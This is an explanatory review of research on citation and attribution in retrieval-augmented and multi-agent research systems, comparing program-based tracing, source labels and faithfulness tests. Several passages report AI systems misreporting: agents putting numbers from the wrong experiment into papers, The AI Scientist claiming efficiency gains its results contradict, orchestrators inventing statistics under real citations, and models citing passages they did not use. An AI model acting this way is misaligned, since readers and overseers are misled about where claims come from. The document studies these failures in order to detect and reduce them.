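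With Qwen3.8-27B, PCG-RAG answered 71.3% of the 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult web-research questions with a fixed collection of pages. The best of the other systems tested scored 65.9%. When the team removed the rules for keeping answers together with their sources, accuracy fell to 66.6%. Keeping track of sources therefore seems to help the model answer correctly, and it also helps readers check the answers.

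Zheng and colleagues came closest to measuring support in a small test on BrowseComp-Plus. They reviewed 40 questions and dropped 13 because the retrieved evidence was incomplete. For the other 27, they checked whether the passages in the final prompt connected the right person or thing to the requested fact. PCG-RAG's passages did so for all 27 questions, and passages chosen only for relevance did so for 26. A difference of one question is no evidence of an advantage, and the researchers checked the passages in the prompt rather than those an answer cited.

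### Programs written one step at a time

PyRAG's planner writes the whole program before seeing any search results. Newer systems write a few lines, run them, look at the results and write more. *Programmatic Search Agents* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model functions to retrieve, filter, rank and extract passages and to remove duplicates. Variables persist between pieces of code, so the model can return to earlier results without searching again.

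This system was designed to address a problem with ordinary search tools, which can find evidence and then fail to pass it to the model. In one such tool, 42.7% of the supporting passages that reached the last selection stage never reached the model. On BrowseComp-Plus, the system averaged 55.5% across five models, compared with 47.9% for agents that could only change the query and 48.1% for agents that called the same functions one stage at a time. One model did unusually badly with stage-by-stage calls, and excluding it shrinks the lead over that method from 7 points to 3.

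Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) released *OpenSaC*, an open-source library that lets coding agents such as Codex search the web in this way. On 169 questions from BrowseComp, it raised accuracy from 82.2% to 85.2% and cut the average time from 473 to 330 seconds. The gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance, since 14 answers changed from wrong to right and nine changed from right to wrong. The time saved, however, was similar on a second benchmark.

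Both systems keep a source identifier or web address with each passage, but the model writes the answer outside the program after reading the results. The code records how the model found its evidence but not which passages it used for each sentence, so any citations in the answer would again be direct citations. Neither paper measured the quality of such citations.

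## GenProve and other models that write source labels with the answer

The main alternative to writing a program is for the model to cite sources directly, but in more detail. After each sentence of the answer, the model writes a label that identifies the source sentence and describes how the answer uses it. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to do this.

### What a label contains

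A GenProve label has three parts: a document number, a sentence number within that document, and a relation. There are three possible relations:

- **Quotation:** the answer copies the source's wording, with at most small grammatical changes.
- **Compression:** the answer condenses one or more source sentences.
- **Inference:** the answer draws a conclusion that follows from the sources, although they don't state it.

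Suppose S3, on where the Ohio River starts and ends, is the first sentence of document 0, and S17, on its length, is the first sentence of document 1. Numbering starts at zero, so the model might write:

`The Ohio runs 981 miles from Pittsburgh to Cairo. [PROVE: ("0", "0", "Compression"), ("1", "0", "Quotation")]`

A reader can check a quotation at a glance, while an inference needs more thought.

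To train the model, Wei and colleagues built a dataset called ReFInE from a public collection of questions, retrieved documents and long answers. GPT-4o proposed labels for each sentence of the answers, and three annotators removed or corrected badly formed labels. Three experts then checked that the cited sentences supported the answer and that each relation was right.

The paper lists 12,540 "instances" for supervised training, 5,256 for reinforcement learning and 4,838 for testing. These are probably counts of labels rather than answers, because the dataset has 22,138 labels at an average of 7.6 per answer, or only about 2,900 answers. The paper's percentages for correctly formatted output also all fit a test set of 658 answers.

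### How GenProve learns to write labels

Training starts from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and has two stages. In the supervised stage, the model learns to reproduce the reference answers with their labels. In the reinforcement learning stage, it writes several answers to each question, and training favors those that score above the group's average.

*Reward = α × answer similarity + β × label F1*

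The weights α and β set the balance between the two parts:

1. **Answer similarity.** For each sentence the model wrote, the system finds the reference sentence closest in meaning. If the two are close enough, the sentence scores their ROUGE-L overlap, and otherwise 0. The system averages these scores over the model's sentences.
2. **Label F1.** For each reference sentence, the system finds the closest sentence the model wrote and compares their labels. Precision is the share of the model's labels that match, and recall is the share of the reference labels that the model reproduced. The system averages the F1 scores over the reference sentences.

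A label matches only if all three parts are the same. If the reference had "Compression" for both sources in the Ohio example, only one of the model's two labels would match. Precision, recall and F1 would each be 0.5, even though the model cited exactly the right sentences.

Label F1 is therefore very different from ALCE's citation F1. Label F1 measures agreement with one set of reference labels, and the reward does not test for entailment. A model that cites another sentence containing the same fact gets no credit.

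### Better labels, but not clearly better answers

Wei and colleagues compared GenProve with 14 general models, which received a prompt with one worked example. Three people also rated the labels for 200 questions on a scale from 0 to 5. These are the results for GenProve, its untrained base model and four of the strongest general models:

| Model | Label F1 | Human rating, all labels | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
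|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.9 | 3.17 | 3.22 | 2.33 | 0.63 |
| Kimi K2 | 29.7 | 2.44 | 3.85 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 32.5 | 2.63 | 3.36 | 0.82 | 1.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9 | 3.23 | 3.95 | 1.28 | 0.16 |
| GLM-4.5 | 44.6 | 2.90 | 3.59 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| GenProve | 51.2 | 3.83 | 4.16 | 2.57 | 1.94 |

GenProve ranked first on every measure, but label F1 is a poor indicator of the quality of the other models' labels. GPT-5's label F1 was less than half of GLM-4.5's, yet people rated GPT-5's labels higher. GenProve was also trained on the dataset's labeling conventions, while the general models had to infer them from a prompt.

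Every model in the table except untrained Qwen3-8B did worst on inference. This is partly because a model scores 0 for a relation if the reference uses it and the model's answer doesn't. A model that drew a sound conclusion from the right sentence but labeled it "Compression" could therefore score 0 for inference. The low scores show that models rarely label their inferences as inferences, but not that they infer badly.

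GenProve's answers themselves are no better. GenProve had the highest ROUGE-L, but it was trained on reference answers in the same style as those used for scoring. Human raters gave its text 4.29 out of 5 and Gemini's 4.36. A model acting as judge gave GenProve's text 3.98 and untrained Qwen3-8B's 4.02.

Wei and colleagues also scored GenProve only on which documents it cited, ignoring sentence numbers and relations. Its document-level F1 was 92.4, compared with 73.1 for the plain ALCE prompt and 81.1 for the best earlier system in their table. The comparison with ALCE is doubtful because the recall listed for it, 73.6, is exactly the figure Gao and colleagues reported for ChatGPT on ASQA in 2023. If Wei and colleagues copied the ALCE row from that paper, the two systems probably answered different questions under different scoring rules, and the 19-point gap is weak evidence that GenProve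 cites documents more accurately.

The team also trained versions with parts of the method removed:

| Version | Label F1 | ROUGE-L | Model judge's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 32.5 | 51.8 | 2.25 |
| Supervised stage only | 50.5 | 56.1 | 2.62 |
| Both stages, rewarding answer similarity only | 24.7 | 36.9 | 2.20 |
| Both stages, rewarding label F1 only | 60.3 | 38.7 | 2.71 |
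| Both stages, full reward | 51.2 | 57.3 | 3.14 |

Nearly all of the improvement in label F1 came from the supervised stage. Reinforcement learning with the full reward added only 0.7 points, which could be chance on a test set of this size. The judge's score rose more.

Rewarding similarity alone lowered similarity. A likely cause is that the similarity reward averages over the sentences the model wrote, so a model can score well by writing one safe sentence and leaving out the rest of the answer. The label reward averages over the reference sentences, so it penalizes omissions.

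### Declaring an operation and performing it

GenProve's relations resemble the modules in GenerationPrograms, but they are labels rather than instructions. The system runs `compression(S3)` when it executes a program, whereas GenProve's model writes "Compression" after it has finished the sentence. The model could have written that sentence from memory and added the same label.

In Wei and colleagues' examples, GenProve left some factual sentences without labels, or wrote labels so late that they no longer lined up with their sentences. A program can't make either mistake, because the system works out the citations from the function calls. In another example, GenProve cited a sentence that was on the right topic but didn't contain the fact it was cited for. A program can make a similar mistake if a module adds a fact that its inputs lack.

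A module's name isn't always an accurate description of what it did either, as when the paraphrase changed the meaning of S4. But the trace still records which sentences the module received.

Labels can describe more kinds of writing than the modules can perform. GenerationPrograms has no operation for inference, so it can't subtract a start time from an end time. A model that writes labels can state the result, cite the sources of both times and label both citations "Inference". The subtraction may still be wrong, but the reader can see what to check. Writing labels also takes less compute, since the model produces some extra text in one pass instead of making a separate call for each operation.

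### Pointers that code fills in

When the source is a table or other structured data, the model can write a pointer to a value instead of the value itself. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) called this method SymGen in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*. In a report on a basketball game, the model writes `{{ visitor.city }}` where the visiting team's city belongs. Code then looks up that field and inserts "Portland". A reader who hovers over the word can see which field it came from.

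SymGen's method falls between writing source labels and writing a program. The model writes a sentence containing a pointer to a data field, and code replaces the pointer with the field's value, so the model can't miscopy it. A pointer can also contain a calculation, such as adding the scores of the first two quarters to get the half-time score. The model still writes the surrounding words, so it could put the right score in a sentence that names the wrong winner.

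Three of the researchers checked 20 basketball reports and judged whether each pointer led to the field that the sentence was about. With GPT-3.5, 99.8% of pointers did, and with GPT-4, 99.5% did. A baseline that searched the finished text for values that also appeared in the data identified the right field only 35.4% and 46.1% of the time, respectively. The same number can appear in many fields of a basketball table, so a matching value is weak evidence of its source.

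Torroba Hennigen and colleagues then tested whether the pointers helped readers. They recruited 60 people online, and each checked four reports, two with hover links and two without, against the game's statistics. In some of the reports, the researchers had introduced an error by replacing one pointer with another whose value differed by no more than 2.

With links, people took 20% less time on average, felt 5% more confident and found the task 14% easier. They were no better at finding the errors, although hovering over the altered number would have shown that it came from the wrong field. These results are mixed, and the study used versions of only five reports, but they suggest that precise citations mainly save readers time, as in Slobodkin and colleagues' study of short citations.

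### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Matching values is also a poor way to check research papers written by AI agents. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers from a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on 15 open research problems. The benchmark includes the files the agents produced, so the researchers could look for the source of each reported number.

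They labeled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. After they set aside 45 that weren't results, 158 of the remaining 211 came from the right source and 53 did not. Six of those 53 were missing from the agent's files, and the other 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, measure or run. They had deliberately sampled many numbers that an automatic checker had approved. After they adjusted for this, misattributed values made up about 81% of unsupported numbers.

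In one paper, an agent reported a standard deviation from another experiment as the error of its proposed method. In another, the only match for a "CNOT overhead multiplier" of 1.57 was a log line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds.

A check that only looks for the number somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported values. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the words around it in the file. It repeats the search with slightly altered numbers to rule out coincidence. Of the 85 numbers that passed, 78 came from the right source. But most of the numbers that failed were also properly sourced, so failing isn't evidence of an error. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labelers, recognized far more of the properly sourced numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones.

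Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert values directly from result files instead of retyping them, and expect this to prevent most of these errors. SymGen uses essentially the same method. It would prevent copying mistakes and record where each number came from, but an agent could still point to the wrong field. SymGen's pointers were over 99% accurate on basketball tables with clear field names. An agent's files can contain thousands of entries with names like `rel_l2_std`, so its pointers might be less accurate.

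### Labels that point to tool calls

*TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shares some authors with GenProve and extends its labels to agents that answer questions about images. These agents can use tools to describe an image, read the text in it, search the web or do arithmetic. Each sentence of the answer comes with a record that names a tool call, quotes the part of its output that supports the sentence, and gives one of GenProve's three relations.

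A record must pass four checks:

1. It has the required format.
2. The agent really made the tool call.
3. The quoted text really appears in that call's output.
4. The output supports the sentence in the way that the relation claims.

Ordinary code could perform the first three, but the fourth takes judgment. In training, an answer earns a reward only if it is correct and every record passes. The reward increases with the share of the agent's tool calls that the answer cites, which discourages unnecessary calls.

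The trained model answered 78.2% of questions correctly, compared with 70.9% for the same base model trained to use tools without records. It made 3,486 tool calls over the test set, compared with 4,949 for the other model. Its records matched the reference records with an F1 of 90.5, and a judge model accepted every record in 93.6% of its answers.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that these checks don't prove that the model used the evidence it cites. When they prepared the training data, they tested each record by removing each piece of cited evidence, and kept only records where this changed the answer or its citations. This filters out some citations that made no difference, but the trained model's new answers don't go through the test.

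### Citing while writing or afterward

GenProve and TRACER both cite sources as they write. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* tested whether this works better than adding citations to a finished draft. It used Llama 3.1 8B on four collections, two of questions and two of statements that need sources. The most direct comparison is between the two versions that used ordinary retrieval:

| Collection | Correctness, direct | Correctness, afterward | Coverage, direct | Coverage, afterward |
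|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 31.9 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 62.0 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 16.7 | 9.3 | 57.7 | 78.0 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28.2 | 27.2 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 76.9 | 67.1 | 70.2 | 75.4 |

Correctness is the F1 score against the listed correct citations. Direct citation scored higher in three of the four collections, though only barely on REASONS. After-the-fact citation had higher coverage in all four. The paper recommends after-the-fact citation for most high-stakes uses and direct citation where precision matters most.

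The evidence for that advice is weak. The paper defines coverage as the share of correct citations that appear in the response, which sounds the same as recall. Yet after-the-fact citation on ALCE had a coverage of 62.0 and a recall of 27.7, so it's unclear what the coverage scores measure. Also on ALCE, after-the-fact citation without retrieval scored 88.1 for correctness, far above any method with retrieval. That is hard to believe, and it conflicts with the paper's conclusion that retrieval matters most.

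### No direct test against a program

No study appears to have compared GenProve, SymGen or TRACER with a program-based system on the same data. GenProve's label F1 of 51.2 can't be compared with GenerationPrograms' citation F1 scores, which come from entailment checks. Wan and colleagues compared their programs with direct citation on the same questions, but a prompted model without special training produced the direct citations.

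The nearest comparison is in *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), from a different team. A citation marker such as "[2]" ordinarily gives a model little information beyond the number. C2-Cite gives each marker a numerical representation averaged from the words of its document, so that the marker carries some of the document's meaning. The team tested it on ALCE's three collections with Llama 3 8B. Two of the rival systems, Attribute First and Blueprint, plan before they write.

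C2-Cite's best version had an average citation F1 of 53.2, compared with 47.1 for Blueprint, 35.3 for the plain ALCE prompt and 23.6 for Attribute First. A model trained to cite can therefore beat systems that plan first. But Attribute First did much better with Gemini Pro in Slobodkin and colleagues' tests, so its low score here may reflect how hard its steps are for a small model. Neither Blueprint nor Attribute First runs a program, so the results don't show how a trained model would compare with GenerationPrograms.

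## Research agents that pass notes instead of running a program

Deep research systems divide their work among agents, much as a program divides it among modules. An agent is a language model with its own instructions and tools, and it may make many calls before it finishes. Each agent passes on its findings as text containing citation markers, and the next agent has to copy the right markers into whatever it writes, because no code works out the citations.

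In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this goes wrong in three open-source systems. Hirsch and Wan are also the first two authors on the GenerationPrograms paper.

### Who does what in the three systems

In May 2026, NVIDIA's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and William Lugoloobi's *TrajectoryKit* were the top three open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, a set of questions that call for long reports. They share three roles:

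- **Searchers** reduce web pages to short extracts or summaries.
- **Researchers** turn that material into notes with citations.
- **The orchestrator** hands out the research tasks and is responsible for the final report.

AI-Q also has a planner, which outlines the report. Its search service, Tavily, returns extracts from the top three pages for each query, plus one short answer that merges them. MS-Agent summarizes each page separately. Its "reporter" agent drafts the report one chapter at a time, and then the orchestrator edits it. In TrajectoryKit, the researcher agents search and read pages themselves, while the orchestrator can request a summary of a single page.

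### Testing an agent against its own inputs

The usual citation score compares a finished report with its sources. Hirsch and colleagues instead compare each sentence an agent writes with the text that agent received. Suppose a researcher's notes state that the Ohio starts in Pittsburgh (citing S3), that it runs 981 miles (citing S17) and that Louisville stands on it (citing nothing). An orchestrator using these notes could make four types of error:

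| Error | What went wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The inputs don't fully support the sentence. | The Ohio starts in Pittsburgh and floods every spring. (S3) |
| Uncited input reliance | The sentence depends on an input that has no citation. | The Ohio passes Louisville. (S3) |
| Uncited output | The inputs have citations, but the sentence has none. | The Ohio runs 981 miles. |
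| Insufficient citations | The sentence leaves out a citation it needs. | The Ohio starts in Pittsburgh and runs 981 miles. (S3) |

The test uses GPT-5 mini as a judge and looks for the errors in that order:

1. The judge copies out every input passage that supports the sentence, and code confirms that the copies are exact. If the passages together don't entail the sentence, it is a hallucination.
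2. The judge identifies the citations for each passage. If the passages with citations don't entail the sentence without the others, the error is uncited input reliance.
3. The judge identifies the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is uncited output.
4. The method keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these no longer entail it, the citations are insufficient.

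Verbatim extracts get a simpler test, which checks only whether cutting them out of the page changed or obscured their meaning.

The method checks for local support and checks the citation markers. It doesn't check whether the inputs are true, so an agent that accurately repeats a false note passes. It can also label a true statement a hallucination. In one case, AI-Q's orchestrator added details about a Japanese consumer study that were in none of its inputs, but some of those details do appear in the study it cited. The model may have remembered them from training.

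To check the method, two graduate students independently labeled each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled any disagreements. The method gave the same label as the students 76% of the time, which is well above chance with six possible labels but still leaves about one in four wrong. It also agreed with them on which input sentences gave the support in 75% of relevant cases. The students checked only one of the three systems.

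### One page is easier than several

Hirsch and colleagues ran the systems on 20 questions and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question.

| System | Agent | Model | Items checked | With an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 193 | 30.9% |
| AI-Q | Planner | GPT-5.2 | 121 | 22.0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 200 | 70.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, merged answers | Tavily | 192 | 62.0% |
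| AI-Q | Searcher, extracts | Tavily | 189 | 3.8% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 183 | 16.8% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | GPT-5 mini | 190 | 61.6% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 170 | 46.6% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, page summaries | GPT-5 nano | 110 | 0.9% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, extracts | GPT-5 nano | 110 | 6.4% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 176 | 92.5% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 200 | 50.0% |
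| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, page summaries | gpt-oss-20b | 154 | 14.9% |

Agents that worked on one page at a time made errors in 1% to 15% of cases. AI-Q's merged answers drew on only three pages, and 62% of their sentences had errors. TrajectoryKit gives the clearest comparison because it uses the same model throughout. Its error rate rose from 14.9% for summaries of single pages to 50.0% for researcher agents, which combine several pages, and 92.5% for the orchestrator, which combines the researchers' work.

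Fusion modules also merge sources, but Wan and colleagues found that inputs supported 90% to 96% of fused sentences, the best rate of any module. A fusion module usually receives a few chosen sentences, whereas these agents receive whole pages or several sets of notes. The model also matters. Hallucinations made up 31% of the errors by AI-Q's orchestrator and 79% of those by its researcher, which uses a much smaller model. That means about 10% of the orchestrator's sentences and 56% of the researcher's had unsupported content. GPT-5.2, the orchestrator's model, therefore merged long notes about as reliably as GPT-4o fused a few sentences.

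It seems sensible for a program to give each fusion few inputs and a strong model. A direct test would compare one model's error rates when fusing two, four and eight sentences.

### Finding where an error began

Citation recall in the final reports was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. To find out which agent caused each failure, Hirsch and colleagues worked backward with the same test, starting with the agent that wrote the sentence in the final report. If that agent failed, they blamed it and stopped. If it passed, they tested the agents that had written the supporting passages, and continued until they found an error or reached a web page.

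One of AI-Q's errors began with a search about the US Space Force and the region between Earth and the Moon:

1. **Searcher.** Tavily's merged answer described a new coordination office and added that tracking data would go into joint databases for military and civilian users. None of the pages it had retrieved mentioned this.
2. **Researcher.** The note repeated the commitment and attached the web addresses of two real articles that Tavily had supplied.
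3. **Orchestrator.** The final report referred to "plans to integrate tracking data" into shared databases and cited three articles.

The researcher and orchestrator both passed the test because each accurately repeated its input. A reader would see a cautious sentence with three real citations, none of which supported the plan.

In another example, a research agent made up a procedure for scheduling changes to the size of a computing cluster, including commands that don't exist, and cited the official documentation. The orchestrator's summary kept the citation but reduced the procedure to a vague remark about schedules, which made the invention harder to spot.

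Such chains were not typical. The search traced 84.7% of AI-Q's final errors to the orchestrator, 14.8% to researchers and 0.4% (apparently a single error) to a searcher. It traced 52.6% of MS-Agent's errors to the orchestrator and the rest to the reporter. It traced all of TrajectoryKit's errors to the orchestrator.

These figures probably understate how many problems began earlier, because the search works backward and stops at the first failure it finds. If a researcher invented a fact and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the search would attribute the problem only to the orchestrator.

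*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes an earlier method that can continue past the first failure. It traces an unsupported claim back through intermediate texts to find where the claim first appeared. Metropolitansky and Larson studied book summaries that a model had produced by summarizing sections and then combining the summaries. Of the unsupported claims the method correctly detected, 20% entered in the first round, 47% in the middle round and 32% in the last. This also suggests that merging is the risky part, although each version of the method detected only about 24 such claims on average.

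The systems also differed in the kinds of errors they made. About 70% of the errors by AI-Q's orchestrator involved citations, and the rest were hallucinations. MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited the internal ID of a note, such as "02e74b", which means nothing to a reader. Hallucinations made up only about 11% of its final errors.

In TrajectoryKit, they made up 95%. The orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it. TrajectoryKit's reports still scored close to MS-Agent's on the benchmark's measure of report quality, so this measure does little to reveal false citations.

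### Two small fixes

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two separate changes to AI-Q on all 50 of the benchmark's English questions. One added a sentence to the orchestrator's prompt telling it not to use information without citations. The other removed the researchers' notes and left the orchestrator with only the extracts from the pages they cited.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
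|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 | 87.6 | 52.6 |
| With the added instruction | 69.6 | 91.0 | 52.6 |
| With extracts instead of notes | 69.7 | 94.1 | 52.4 |

Recall rose by about 5 points in both cases. The recall scores have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so chance could explain gains of this size. But both fixes also raised precision and neither lowered report quality, which makes a real improvement more likely.

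The second fix gave the orchestrator no new information, because the original notes already had the extracts attached. The notes themselves, written by the system's least reliable agent, apparently added nothing to the report's quality. This is a point in favor of GenerationPrograms, whose modules start from source sentences rather than an agent's account of them.

The added instruction worked best on uncited output, which fell from 48% of the orchestrator's errors to 13%. Citation errors as a whole fell only from 70% to 60%, so the other citation errors must have grown from about 22% to 47% of the total. These are shares of a smaller number of errors, but they suggest that the model often responded to the instruction by adding an inadequate citation.

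### What code could prevent

Because sentences in GenerationPrograms inherit the citations of their inputs, only one of the four errors, hallucination, can still happen there. If a program had prevented all the citation errors in the final reports, a rough upper limit on recall would be:

*Highest recall = 100 − (percentage of unsupported sentences × share of errors that are hallucinations)*

For AI-Q, this gives 100 − (41.3 × 0.31), or about 87%. The limit would be about 92% for MS-Agent but only 12% for TrajectoryKit. Recording sources in code would help most when a strong model loses track of citations and very little when a weak model invents facts. The actual gains would be smaller because fixing a citation error could reveal an earlier hallucination that the search had not reached.

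The Space Force error would also remain if a program did the work, because the program would pass on the same article addresses, which were the inputs to the false answer. But the program would record that step, so an entailment check could compare the answer with the three pages and catch the error before it spread.

Inherited citations are useful only if each step has few inputs. TrajectoryKit's researcher agents don't cite sources for individual sentences, so Hirsch and colleagues credited each sentence with every page its researcher had found. This applies the program's inheritance rule to a whole agent, and it gives a reader far too many pages to check.

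AI-Q already uses code to check citations. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the code compares citations with the sources the system retrieved and removes citations it can't verify. This catches invented web addresses but not real pages that don't support the claim. In a later version of the *Architecture Overview*, a separate writer agent produces the final report, so the 84.7% figure describes an older design.

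*Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a compromise in which agents keep source identifiers in their text and the writer turns them into a bibliography at the end. Every agent uses the same labels, but a model still has to copy them correctly at each step.

Hirsch and colleagues did not test a program-based system, so their study can't show whether one would write better reports. The closest evidence comes from data analysis. *VeriGraph* (2026) presents an agent that builds a graph of its evidence and generates the answer from the graph. The agent scored 87.6 for evidence support, 14 points above the best agent that worked in ordinary text. On one benchmark, however, it scored 3.3 for content and 3.6 for format, while commercial models that answered directly scored at least 4.6. *VeriGraph* attributes the gap to the judge's preference for flowing prose.

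### A proposal to record the support for each claim

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that research agents need more than a log of their actions. In one example, an automated research system called The AI Scientist tried to make neural network training more efficient. Its method improved accuracy but used 23% more computation, yet the system's paper still claimed better efficiency. The logs showed what the system had run, but evaluators needed hours to work out how it had reached that conclusion.

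Their proposed record is a graph with three kinds of node:

- **Sources**, with an address, the relevant excerpt and the time of retrieval.
- **Reasoning steps**, with the inference, its type (deduction, induction or synthesis) and the model that made it.
- **Claims**, with their wording and position in the report.

Each link records whether one item supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another. Support links also have a strength from 0 to 1. The system would check these links while writing and withhold any claim that failed the check.

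Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures. Coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to sources, and soundness is the share of citations whose source entails the claim. Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses. Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to check a claim.

GenerationPrograms would get a perfect score for coverage by design. It would do worse on contradictions, because a conflicting source that the planner did not use does not appear in the trace.

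The soundness formula tests each source separately, which is a flaw that matters for fusion. If two sources support a claim only when taken together, as S17 and S21 did in the Ohio answer, both would fail, although they pass under ALCE's rules.

The proposal includes a worked example but no test on a real system. It also doesn't specify who writes the reasoning steps. If the model describes its own reasoning, the description may be wrong, whereas a program's trace comes from running the steps. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that keeping a graph doesn't guarantee it matches what the system ran.

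Even an accurate record can be hard to use. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) reports a test in which six AI auditors checked claims from a research agent called Kosmos, whose report gave one figure as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. The correct figure was in the agent's files, but the dataset summary only pointed to another file that contained it. Three auditors missed the error.

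## Tests of whether the cited source was really used

An accurate record of sources does not show whether the answer depended on them. To test this, researchers change the sources, run the model again and compare the answers. Wallat and colleagues set out two conditions for a faithful citation. Changing the relevant fact in the cited source should change the answer or lead the model to use other evidence. Adding irrelevant text to the sources should not change the citation if the answer stays the same.

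### Planting the answer's words in another document

Wallat and colleagues tested the condition about irrelevant text. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer, Cohere, trained to cite sources, and a collection of real user questions called Natural Questions. The test has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved documents and cites them.
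2. The researchers copy a short statement from the answer, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to a document that the model had not cited for that statement.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for the statement.

Two words without context are not evidence, so a model that cites a document because it contains them is probably just matching words. When the researchers planted the words in a randomly chosen document, the model cited it in 12% of cases. The rate was 55% for documents the answer already cited for something else, and 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but never cited. The figure of "up to 57%" unfaithful citations comes from this last result.

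The test shows how a model chooses its citations, but not where its answer came from. A model could read the answer in one document and then choose which document to cite by matching words. Its citations would be unreliable even though it hadn't answered from memory.

### Repeating the test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, and added a control. They ran each altered prompt again without the planted words and subtracted the rate at which the model cited the same passage anyway.

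In one of their examples, the question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article about him. The researchers then copied four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

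These are the percentages of claims for which the model's citation moved to the altered passage, after subtracting the control:

| Collection | Words planted in a retrieved passage that the model had not cited | Words planted in a passage from a different question |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 2.1% |

The first three collections use Wikipedia, while RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers, so the reason for its low rate is unclear.

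The control made almost no difference for these two kinds of passage. Removing the planted words from a retrieved passage restores the original prompt, and the model then gives its original answer, which did not cite that passage for the claim. When the passage came from another question and had no planted words, the model cited it in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

The control matters much more for a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. When the researchers counted a citation anywhere in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage in 79% to 90% of cases. That rate isn't evidence that the planted words caused the citations, because without them the model cited the passage in 100% of cases. The researchers had selected passages that the answer already cited. When they counted only citations attached to the right claim, the planted words had an effect in 11% to 20% of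 cases.

The lack of a control therefore probably doesn't explain the 57% rate that Wallat and colleagues found. The citation format may matter more. Command R+ can cite several documents for one statement, so it can add the altered document to its existing citations. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original one. The models also differ, and Wallat and colleagues counted only cases where the original statement reappeared in the new answer.

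Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that their results could also mean the model treated the altered passage as weak support. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the planted words really are in the altered passage. The plot summary, for example, mentions the Joker and ends with "Heath Ledger plays the". Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this reading fits.

They also tested Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other teams had built from the same Qwen model and trained with reinforcement learning to give correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model. Of 12 comparisons, 11 showed no significant difference, and in the other, R-Search did worse on RAGTruth (5.9% compared with 2.9%). The study would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more, but could easily have missed a smaller one. It also gave the agents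 fixed passages instead of letting them search, so they might behave differently in normal use.

The result is unsurprising because the rewards did not depend on whether the citations were right. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the planting test to training and penalizing a model when its citation follows the planted words.

### Changing a fact in the sources

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the other condition, that changing a fact in the source should change the answer. Their method, value substitution, works as follows:

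1. The model answers a question from retrieved passages.
2. The researchers find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. They replace it with a false one throughout the passages and their titles.
3. The model answers the question again. If it gives the false number, it took the number from the passages. If it gives the original number, it answered from memory. If it gives neither, the researchers discard the case.

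In one example, the release year of *Smokey and the Bandit* was changed from 1977 to 1952 in every passage, but the model still wrote 1977 and cited three of the passages. When the year of the first iPhone was changed to 1967, the model wrote that Apple had released it on June 29, 1967. The citations for this false answer are faithful because the answer follows the altered text.

Abbas and colleagues ran the test on 800 questions from ASQA with ALCE's prompt. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory:

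| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Source-based claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

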